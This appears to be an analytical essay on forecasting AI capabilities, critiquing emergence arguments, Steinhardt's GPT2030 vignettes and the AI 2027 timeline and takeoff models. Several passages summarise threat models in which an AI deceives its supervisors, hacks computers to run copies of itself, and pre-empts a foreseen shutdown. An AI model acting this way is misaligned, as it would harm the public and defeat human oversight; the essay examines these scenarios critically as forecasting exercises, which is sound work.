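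*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) states both that models predictably become more capable with more investment and that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably. Emergent abilities are by definition the ones that smaller models' scores did not predict, so past cases of emergence are a poor basis for predicting that a specific ability will emerge.

An argument from emergence is even weaker support for a forecast of when an ability will appear. Google's LaMDA models needed five times as much compute as GPT-3 to make the same jump in arithmetic. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that difference between the two developers amounts to about 17 months.

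### Steinhardt's case for qualitative change

Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* contains the best defence of statement 3. Its title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a larger amount of the same thing can behave in a new way. A small amount of uranium doesn't start a nuclear reaction, but enough of it packed together does. Water is wet, although a single water molecule isn't. Steinhardt calls any such change emergence, whether sudden or gradual, so he uses the word more broadly than Wei and colleagues do.

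*Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), the first argument in the series, gives four examples from machine learning. Steinhardt did not write the last column of the table, but it affects which conclusions the examples can support.

| What grew | What changed | Steinhardt's date | Same method throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Learning from data became practical | About 1995 | No |
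| Compute and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler algorithms | About 2015 | No |
| Language models | They began to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt | 2020 | Largely |
| Training time | Networks that had memorised their data began to generalise | 2021 | Yes |

In the storage example, Warren Weaver suggested statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first working model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 by 1990. Researchers call the training-time example grokking. After 1,000 steps of training on certain logic and mathematics problems, a network answered every training problem correctly but almost no new ones. After a million steps, it answered nearly all the new ones too.

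Steinhardt admits in the series' *Appendix* that extrapolating from four cases is "pretty sketchy", so he looks at how common emergence is elsewhere. A gecko can climb walls because its feet have tiny bristles, each built from many protein molecules, and no smaller structure would work. Even a fruit fly's eye, which is close to the minimum for detecting objects, has 16,000 cells. Ants need large numbers to form a colony, and a few alone wander and starve. He concludes that we should expect emergence by default in machine learning, and these examples changed his mind about as much as the four cases did.

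Steinhardt's survey lists cases in which a quantitative increase led to a qualitative change, but nobody keeps a list of cases in which it didn't. Adding more examples to the survey won't fix this weakness. He is more cautious about analogy in another essay in the series, on how well experimental findings carry over to larger models. There he concedes that "just invoking physics isn’t a good argument", because physical laws have symmetries that machine learning probably lacks.

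Steinhardt also argues that emergence is speeding up, because his four dates are 20 years, 5 years and 1 year apart. But people remember only the largest changes of the 1990s and notice even small ones from last year, which would produce the same pattern. He mentions this possible bias in a footnote and offers to bet on further transitions anyway.

He would have had a good case that he had won, because progress sped up sharply once reasoning models appeared in 2024. But nothing in the four examples pointed to reasoning models or to 2024. Reasoning models also resemble the storage and compute examples more than the later two, because larger models made a different training method worthwhile. A forecaster who imagines today's method with 100 times the compute can't count such cases as support, since the method changed along with the scale.

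A reader of the 2022 essay objected that it showed, at most, that transitions are hard to predict, and gave no evidence that philosophical reasoning predicts them better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming philosophy was superior. He thought most researchers relied 95% on data, and he preferred about 70%.

Steinhardt later tried to supply the missing premise, that the ability in question will emerge. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* offers two principles for predicting which abilities models will gain. The first is that an ability will likely emerge if it would help a model lower its training error, even if there is little sign of it now. The second is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. He uses these principles to argue that models will likely learn to deceive human supervisors and to choose actions by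 their long-term consequences.

The principle that models learn whatever lowers their training error improves on simply assuming that an ability will emerge, because a reader can ask whether that ability would lower the error. But the principle applies to almost every human skill, since a few trillion tokens include text that a model would predict better if it understood tax law, chess endings or the author's motives. It also doesn't help predict when a model will acquire a given skill.

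### Does scaling add abilities or make them more reliable?

The blogger nostalgebraist based an argument on that gap in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Nostalgebraist accepts that a model that predicted text perfectly would need most human abilities, such as writing a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, and that developers can keep lowering the error. But each gain in intelligence could take one order of magnitude more compute or a hundred, and the abilities people care about most might depend on removing the last bit of error.

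On this view, scaling mostly "de-noises" skills that small models already have. The training penalty is heaviest where a model predicts worst, so as models grow, they improve first in their weakest areas and become passable at nearly everything early on. After that, they make the same mistakes less often. As evidence, nost points out that GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. OpenAI had reported that small models answered "George Washington" for every early American president, but when nost gave small models a list of presidents to continue, the right name was often among their ten most probable answers.

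The comparison with BERT is less damaging to GPT-3 than it looks, because fine-tuning usually gave BERT more examples and always specified the task more clearly. The blogger acknowledges this and concludes that nobody knew what GPT-3 could really do.

A commenter called janus gave the most useful reply, which applies the arithmetic of exact-match scores to whole tasks. For a long task, becoming more reliable amounts to gaining the ability. If a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it, raising the accuracy per token from 90% to 99.9% increases the success rate from about 0.003% to 90%.

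Much of what looks like a series of new abilities since 2021 could be a steady fall in how often models make fatal mistakes. If a model has a small chance f of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, it completes a task of t minutes with probability (1 − f)^t. Its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is then about 0.69 ÷ f minutes. One fatal mistake per 1,000 minutes gives a horizon of about 11.5 hours, and halving the mistake rate doubles the horizon.

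The blogger was also partly right about scaling alone, since most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, nost described reasoning as a game between a babbler that produces ideas and a critic that can throw out a whole line of thought, and suspected that the critic would have to be a separate program around the language model. Developers instead trained models to write out a line of reasoning, reject it and start again in the same output. The diagnosis was good, but the predicted obstacle was much smaller than it seemed.

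### The argument that imitation stops near human level

Owen Cotton-Barratt also expected scaling to slow down, but for a different reason. In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) argues that language models in their simplest form naturally scale to somewhere near human level, because they learn to reproduce what people write, and even a perfect imitation of human writing is no better than human writing. He therefore calls it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

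One reply is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A chemist copies a result from an instrument into a report, while a model predicting that result must work it out from the preceding pages. *Quick thoughts on language models* accepts that the limit of next-token prediction is therefore far above human ability, but doubts that current methods will come anywhere near it. It is sensible to leave the theoretical dispute there, because both arguments describe an ideal predictor, and a forecaster needs to know how far the next model will be from that ideal.

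Cotton-Barratt allowed for exceptions, which have held up better than his main claim. He expected that fine-tuning could push models past human performance on tasks with a clear measure of success, but thought developers would lack the data to do this in the near future for open-ended tasks such as building a profitable company. He also thought that scaffolding, software that feeds a model prompts and passes on its outputs, could give the model time to reflect.

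Models in late 2026 are uneven in roughly this way. They do very well on FrontierMath, whose answers a computer can check, and much worse on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, where a human evaluator must accept the work. Imitation may still level off near human performance, but developers now add so much reinforcement learning that this would not limit the models people use.

### Four errors

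The gap between "some ability" and "ability X" lets in several mistakes, and careful writers make them too.

A forecaster can assume the conclusion when describing the model. In his four catastrophe scenarios, Steinhardt gives GPT2030 human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling, and renames it GPT2030++. He had defended the other six abilities on his list as plausible by 2030, but he justifies this seventh by saying that he asks for "merely" human-level performance, without citing a trend or calculation. The new name at least makes the addition visible. If GPT2030++ then foresees that people will shut it down, the scenario illustrates what a model could do if it could plan, but it isn't evidence that models will be able to plan.

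Another mistake is to give the model one superhuman skill and leave everything else unchanged. In one scenario, a self-copying AI infects most of the world's computers and keeps finding new flaws however often people patch the old ones. The companies that write the software would presumably also have a model that good at finding flaws, and they could search their own code first. Defenders might still lose, for example because they install patches too slowly, but the scenario leaves out this contest. Steinhardt avoids this mistake in his pathogen scenario, where the model understands biology very well but laboratory work remains slow and unreliable.

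Some writers treat unpredictability as evidence for the outcome they already had in mind. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), which Steinhardt wrote, concludes that emergence "predicts a weird and, unfortunately, risk-laden future". Emergence does support "weird", but Steinhardt's argument for the risk of deception does not depend on it. He argues that training on human ratings rewards a model for misleading the raters and that better abilities make this easier.

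The blogger Scott Alexander went further in a reply to the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, quoted in the wiki entry *GPT-4*. He said he had no idea where GPT models would end up, mentioned writing novels and taking over the world, and added, "At this point I will basically believe anything." His reason was that solving protein folding had sounded crazy ten years earlier. One such success is a reason to be less sure of one's doubts, but it doesn't make every crazy-sounding claim equally believable.

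The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the opposite assumption in a newsletter letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. Since apparent jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric, he was sure that people would see deliberate deception by AI "coming from far away". But they would see it only if they were already measuring something that changes early. The researchers who found a metric that smoothed out the jumps in arithmetic knew the right answers and chose that metric after the jumps had been observed, whereas a deceptive model would be giving its testers misleading answers.

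The last mistake is to attribute any result to emergence after the fact. OpenAI reported that examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 more than they helped smaller models, and called this "meta-learning". In a footnote, OpenAI defined the word to cover any mechanism by which examples help, including recognizing patterns already seen in training, but many readers took it to mean that a very large model had begun to learn new tasks on the spot.

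When janus tested translation from French, GPT-3 often failed without examples because it didn't attempt a translation. Once the instruction was clear enough, adding examples didn't improve the results. GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples had mostly shown it what the task was. Steinhardt includes this among his four cases of emergence, so his list is a little weaker than it looks. Forecasters can guard against this mistake by writing down in advance which result would count against emergence. Otherwise they can interpret a jump as confirmation, a gradual rise as an early stage of emergence, and a flat line as a sign that the model is still too small.

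### Ruling out an ability because no model has it

Sceptics argue the reverse of statement 5 when they say that the next models will lack X because today's models lack it. In 2021 nost predicted that larger language models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning but would stay weak at such reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it".

The prediction failed. GPT-6 Astra has worked on long-open mathematical problems and scores higher in mathematics than overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so abstract reasoning is not its weak point.

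The evidence behind the prediction was sound. The blogger had read tens of thousands of samples and seen models contradict themselves repeatedly. In GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore died and later turned up alive. The mistake was to assume that a fault found in every existing model was inherent in the whole approach. In his reply, janus noted that someone looking at GPT-2 could have concluded that language models would never keep track of physical objects, a problem GPT-3 had largely overcome. The blogger's draft did carry a warning that its author no longer endorsed all of it.

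A claim that AI models can't do something needs a reason that will still apply to the next model, and it holds only for the set-up it assumes. Cotton-Barratt gives a good reason why a model will almost certainly fail to give the remainder of a 352-digit number divided by a 219-digit one in a single step. A model can do only a limited amount of computation to produce a single token, and more training data won't remove that limit. But a model that writes out the division or runs a short program can get the answer.

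### Tracing the four vignettes

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (Steinhardt, 10 November 2023) is a good text for practising this kind of reading because it lists the model's abilities before it tells the stories. A reader can check what each step of a story assumes and where that assumption came from. The table lists these assumptions and their sources for the scenario in which a model's drive to gather information becomes uncontrolled.

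| Step | What it assumes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The drive to gather information overrides safety training | A habit can outgrow the training meant to restrain it | An argument about how models learn |
| The model takes over outside computers and runs thousands of copies | Superhuman hacking and suitable hardware | Forecast for 2030, rough estimate of hardware |
| The copies do 50 years of thinking in a week | About 2,500 copies at human speed | Arithmetic |
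| The model foresees a shutdown and acts first | Human-level planning | Stipulation |
| People may fail to stop it | No defender has a comparable model | None, because the premise is unstated |

Tracing the steps also shows that two of the assumptions conflict. The model is supposed to think five times as fast as people, so that it can react to their plans before they finish making them, but it is also supposed to run across many ordinary machines. Steinhardt asked computer engineers about running a large model this way, and one expected it to take a second or more per token. In this calculation he puts human thinking at about four tokens a second, so by that estimate the model would think at a quarter of human speed at best. He considers small data centres a more plausible route, and the assumed speed could still hold there.

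For each scenario, Steinhardt gives a 3% to 20% chance that "something like it" is possible. If a scenario has five steps that must all hold, a total of 3% implies an average chance of about 50% for each step, given the steps before it, and a total of 20% implies about 72%. This is only a rough guide, because his figure also covers variants with different steps. Lowering the chance of the stipulated step from 60% to 30% halves the total.

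The other scenarios depend on different abilities. In the economic competition scenario, the model needs superhuman persuasion and planning, and companies have to let it make their decisions. The self-copying AI needs to be better at hacking than everyone else is at repair, but it hardly needs to plan. In the pathogen scenario, people do the planning and the model contributes an understanding of proteins. Two biologists leaned towards thinking this scenario was infeasible as described, because understanding alone might not replace trials.

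Doubts about human-level planning therefore weaken the scenarios about information and competition but barely affect the other two. Steinhardt found the exercise useful. Some scenarios proved harder to carry out than he had expected, which moderately lowered his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Repairing an unsupported claim

Alexander sensibly followed his remark about believing anything with a list of claims that had dates and confidence levels. Nobody can check the assumption behind GPT2030++, that "human-level planning will emerge as models scale," because it has no date, no test of planning and no amount of scale. A forecaster could follow Alexander's example by replacing it with the following conditional forecast.

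*If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 190 by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that some model will by then complete at least half of a fixed set of 50 software projects. Each project takes a skilled person about four working weeks. The model gets no help after the initial brief, and evaluators who don't know who did the work decide whether it is acceptable.*

The condition replaces "as models scale" with something people can look up. The index would have to rise by about 10 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026, somewhat less than its recent rate of 14. The forecaster must also name the edition of the index, since Epoch AI revises it. The test covers only one kind of planning, and a scenario that depends on another kind will need a separate forecast.

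The 60% is an illustrative judgement. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon for October 2028 that is about four times as long as these projects, which would justify a higher figure. The poor results on the Remote Labor Index are a reason to choose a lower one, because clients reject much work that an automatic checker would pass.

An early sign lets a forecaster revise a forecast before its deadline. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 post by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, prompted a discussion of a scenario called Sable, which relies on a sudden jump in ability. One participant found another scenario, AI 2027, much more realistic because it relies less on such a jump and more on a chain of increasingly capable systems. The participant thought that people should see warning signs if the world were on the path AI 2027 describes. A forecaster has to specify such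 signs in advance, or people will find them only in hindsight.

The growth of time horizons suggests an earlier result that can test the forecast. Going from one-week projects to four-week projects takes two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling. If models are on course to complete half of a set of four-week projects by the end of 2028, they should complete half of a similar set of one-week projects by the end of April 2028. If every model still scores zero, evaluators can count the milestones each model reaches within a project, since that count should rise before models complete whole projects.

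Suppose the forecaster thinks the sign would appear in 90% of the cases where the main forecast comes true and in 30% of the cases where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign by the end of April raises the 60% to

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

and its absence lowers the figure to about 18%. At 18%, a scenario writer can still give the model human-level planning, but only as a supposition. If the index reaches only 180 by the end of 2028, the condition has failed, and the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

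## Writing one future step by step

A conditional forecast connects one assumption to one result. To write out a whole future, a forecaster links many conditional forecasts in order. The forecaster might describe the next six months, take that description as given, work out what would most plausibly happen in the six months after that, and continue in the same way. When two parts conflict, the forecaster goes back and changes one. For example, if a company trains a model in March on chips that leave the factory in June, one of those dates has to change.

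Most authors choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it, as Kokotajlo (2021) points out in *What 2026 looks like*. Real events are not arranged this way, so a writer who wants to be accurate should work forward from the present.

### From chatbots to assistants

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published his story on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. The parts about chatbots and assistants show how each year depends on the one before.

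In 2022, companies tune huge models to hold conversations. People find the chatbots fun but erratic. Programmers want an assistant that can go online and buy a USB stick when told to, and they try to build it by passing a request between several prompted copies of a model. Investors put a lot of money into such apps in 2023, though most of them don't work. The largest models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train, so in 2024 companies stop building bigger ones and tinker with those they have. The assistants still fail because each pass through the model is a snap judgement, and when a program has the model write notes to itself, the text drifts off topic and ends in gibberish.

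Researchers solve that problem in 2025. They build a language model into a larger system and train the whole system by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The system also plays against people, on a website with a million human players, so that it doesn't learn only how to beat other AIs. In 2026 the same method produces assistants that work. Chatbots and assistants merge, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them. Many users ask what the chatbots feel. Training gradually makes the answers more consistent, to avoid embarrassing the companies, and more interesting, to keep users from getting bored. The chatbots end up with a steady, appealing account of their own pains and wishes, but nobody can show whether it is true.

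It would be hard to get from the GPT-3 of 2021 to that last development in a single leap, but each step towards it is fairly ordinary. Some of the events came early. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022.

Kokotajlo found *What 2026 looks like* hard to write. He had to invent many details, and he sometimes kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He later explained in a comment that his median date for advanced AI had been around 2029, but as the story developed, an AI takeover looked imminent by the end of 2026. The takeover happens in his unfinished draft of 2027, which he never published because he found that part confusing to write.

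### Drafting AI 2027

Kokotajlo returned to that year with four co-authors in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published 3 April 2025), which used the same procedure with far more support. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

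They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays one party, such as a company or a government, and decides how it would respond as events unfold. Armies use similar games to prepare for wars. Someone playing a president might have to decide what to do on learning that a rival country has stolen a model, which a trend line can't show. But the players accept the organisers' premises, so a game can show how people might react to a superhuman AI programmer but isn't evidence that one will exist.

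More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Some saw only parts of the text.

The story has two endings that start from roughly the same premises. In the first, the companies and countries keep racing, and the authors say they wrote it without aiming for a particular outcome. In the second, the leading company slows down. The authors wrote this ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well, and it took them several attempts. It is useful for testing what would have to change, but it is a weaker forecast because they knew what sort of ending they wanted before they began.

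The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, an invented firm whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its models are also invented, and the story puts the first of them on the same scale as real ones.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 67 times |
| Agent-1 (invented) | 4 × 10^27 | 200 times |

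OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with two-fifths of the compute that Steinhardt assumed for GPT2030, and has the model years earlier. Its successor, Agent-2, is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. But its research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff. OpenBrain uses each model to help develop the next one.

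### How one model speeds up the next

Forecasts of a single future model usually leave out the research that earlier models could do. Steinhardt, for example, described only the model of 2030. If the models built before then also do research, a year's worth of progress will take less than a year in the later part of the forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the supplements to *AI 2027*, measure this effect with a progress multiplier. They imagine the same company with and without AI help in improving its algorithms, and with almost no growth in compute in either case. If the company needs five weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is 5. The rule for dates is then

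calendar time = human-only research time ÷ progress multiplier

Suppose two steps would each take human researchers 12 months. With a multiplier of 1.5 during the first step and 4 during the second, they take

12 ÷ 1.5 + 12 ÷ 4 = 8 + 3 = 11 months

instead of 24. The second step shrinks more because the first one produced a better research assistant.

The multiplier applies only to software. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from growth in training compute, which faster programming does little to speed up. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace and accounts for half the progress, multipliers of 1.5 and 4 speed up overall progress by factors of 1.25 and 2.5. The two steps then take 9.6 and 4.8 months, or a little over 14 months in total.

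Kokotajlo's objection that 2030 was too late for GPT2030 is an example of this rule. If the last three years of research before 2030 ran at an average multiplier of 3, they would take one year, and GPT2030's abilities would arrive in 2028. If half the progress depends on compute, the time saved drops from 24 months to 18. The objection is therefore strongest for skills that depend on better training methods. Faster research does less to bring forward the 10^28 FLOP that Steinhardt also assumed, since someone still has to make the chips.

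### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The story speeds up sharply once an AI can do all of OpenBrain's programming. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this happens in March 2027 and divide the progress that follows into steps.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best programmer, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
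| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best AI researcher, 30 times faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human's | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000 | | December 2027 |

How do 118 years of human research fit into nine months? The multiplier doesn't wait for the next milestone before it rises. If it grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the research advances, a step that would take people T years takes

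t = (T ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

For the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, the formula gives 19 ÷ 25 × 0.9 ÷ 2.3, or 0.30 years. It gives 0.16 years for the last step. Both match the medians in the published simulation. The first step takes 0.40 years by the formula and 0.3 in the simulation, which includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. By the formula, the three steps together take about ten months.

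The arithmetic is sound, so the result depends on the years and the multipliers that go into it. The figure of 19 years comes from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people need about 10 years of research, at the pace of 2025, to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and another 5 to match its best one. Total research then grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. They define a superintelligent researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median, measured in doublings. Total research must therefore grow by 1.5 twice more:

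15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the 5 years were 10, the same calculation would give 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, and the step would take 11 months instead of less than 4. The authors give an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years for the 19 years, and 2.4 to a million years for the 95 years, though they think the upper end of the second range is probably too high.

They also built the multipliers from judgements. A superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster, but the company would still have to wait for experiments to run and think about the results. So they listed ways faster programming could get more out of each experiment, such as giving all the company's chips to the most urgent project or catching bugs before a run begins. Their guesses multiplied together came to 5.8, and they settled on 5.

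When they used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high and relied on two other methods, based mainly on small surveys of researchers, which gave 26 and 24. Dropping an absurd result was reasonable, but the multiplier of 5 came from the same method. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention this as a reason to suspect that 5 may be too high, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies heavily on intuition.

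### Experiments and compute as a limit

Many critics doubt that research can speed up so much. One version of the objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can go at most 10 times faster (1 ÷ 0.1), no matter how quickly AI does everything else.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If running experiments takes half of all research time and AI can't shorten it, then by Amdahl's law AI could at most double the pace of research. But an AI that chooses experiments three times as informative as the ones people would choose needs only a third as many, so the pace can more than double. The logic is right, and the remaining dispute is about how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments.

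They have little evidence for that. They asked eight friends who had worked as researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with 3.25 times for research taste alone. These answers describe differences between people. To reach multipliers of 250 and 2,000, the forecasters also have to assume that greater skill keeps speeding up research well beyond the human range. They expect at least a thousandfold improvement to be possible there, because they see no sign of returns levelling off among the best humans.

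Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. One of the surveys behind the multiplier of 25 accounts for this. If everyone in the company works 30 times faster, each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. That reduces the 30-fold speedup to about 7-fold, and the remaining factors (more workers, better workers, less variety among them) bring the total to 26.

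This estimate is very sensitive to the poll. If a tenth of the compute cut the pace to 20% instead of 40%, a thirtieth would cut it to about 9%. The factor of 7 would fall to less than 3, and the final multiplier would be about 10.

The economic version of the dispute is about r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that do their own research improve faster and faster, even without new chips. If r is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 once experiments are counted, and that efficiency can improve less than tenfold. Tom Davidson put r at 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland use about 4.

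Their r of 4 follows from assuming that 5 years separate a median researcher from a top one. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is 0.6 of a doubling, and they assume that it makes the AI 5 times as productive, which is 2.3 doublings. If the gap were 10 years, r would be 2.3. They defend a high value by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, which misses what old algorithms could not have done with any amount of compute. That may be true, but nobody has measured how much it adds. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that much algorithmic progress appears only at larger scale. Since this forecast keeps the scale of training fixed, that finding is a reason to lean towards the critics.

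### A curve that reaches infinity

All of this begins with a superhuman coder in March 2027. Another supplement, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, argues for that date, and its argument drew the most detailed criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecast's text and code and objected above all to the shape of one curve.

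The forecasters started from METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. They put the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and its first doubling time at 4.5 months. Then they put about 40% of their probability on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and the sum of this endless series is finite:

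4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. As a function of time in months, it is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The horizon's starting value does not affect the 45 months, so a horizon that began at a nanosecond would still become infinite on the same day.

The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that keeps the first doubling time. It assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

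| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

One of the two main forecasters chose 1.5 months as the horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the other chose 10 years. This would put their dates more than two years apart on the ordinary curve, but only eight months apart on the accelerating one. The dates therefore depend mostly on the curve, and the forecasters fixed the accelerating curve's 10% without giving a reason for that number or any range around it.

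The 11 past data points are too few to settle which curve is right. The critique fits two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both match closely. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a few months. Six different curves, each with a plausible story behind it, give arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. None of the six is meant as a forecast, and most give a date within about ten years, so the exercise supports wide uncertainty more than a late date.

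The critique also ran the code backwards in time and found that the equation for research speed-ups implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated the speed-up from AI at between 3% and 30%. The "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially because the code added these speed-ups to it. The critique also found that a graph the forecasters had circulated as their prediction had not come from the model.

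Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted several mistakes, including the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They also withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve but kept the curve itself. They think going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from 1 day to 10 days, since someone who can manage a century-long project has few new skills left to learn. They also argued that forecasters have to estimate what nobody has measured, and that their model was still the least bad one available.

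The reply about very long tasks is partly convincing, but it supports acceleration only at long horizons, whereas the original curve accelerates from 15 minutes. Lifland's revised model partly addresses this by delaying the acceleration in many of its runs. This did not satisfy titotal. Near its end, the curve goes from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and it's hard to say what a company could change in that time to cause the jump.

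Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws matter. *The practical value of flawed models*, by someone who had also run the code, describes setting the chance of the accelerating curve to nearly zero because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the substance of the criticism but argues that the critique sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. In the discussion under the critique, one commenter said the forecast had some value as the intuition of well-informed people, but much less than readers would think if they took it for a plain extrapolation. Lifland conceded that he had probably fitted some settings to his existing beliefs without meaning to. The calculation therefore seems to show that 2027 is consistent with the forecasters' other beliefs about AI, while adding little independent evidence for those beliefs.

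### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced both supplements with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder that can replace a company's whole programming staff. To estimate when that happens, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in chips or staff delays the automated coder. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human's. In the third, AI does all the research, and what happens depends on whether its taste improves faster than good ideas become hard to find.

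With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old model with its accelerating curve. The table shows what accounts for the difference of about five years.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New settings, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
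| Compute needed for experiments | 1 year |

The first row includes a mistake that is easy to make with the simple rule for calendar time. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. But improvements get harder to find, and a company working twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so part of the gain fades. The team also found a bug in how the old code estimated speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder. titotal's backward run had suggested a problem with the same equation.

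The last row is a partial concession to the objection about experiments. The change in the third stage is larger still. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the total time for all the doublings was finite, as with the time horizons. In the new model's median case, with better taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and growing compute can speed up progress in the rest. A rapid rise to superintelligence is now one possibility among several.

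The accelerating time horizon remained the default. The argument for it was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. Users can switch to plain exponential growth instead. With Kokotajlo's settings, this delays the automated coder by five years, or by much less if horizons keep doubling every four months.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reduced their dependence on this choice. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that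 the automated coder will correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

An uplift of 20 is easier to interpret than an infinite time horizon, but nobody knows today's value. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. If the true value is 1.04 and the other settings stay the same, the automated coder arrives almost two years later, in 2030.

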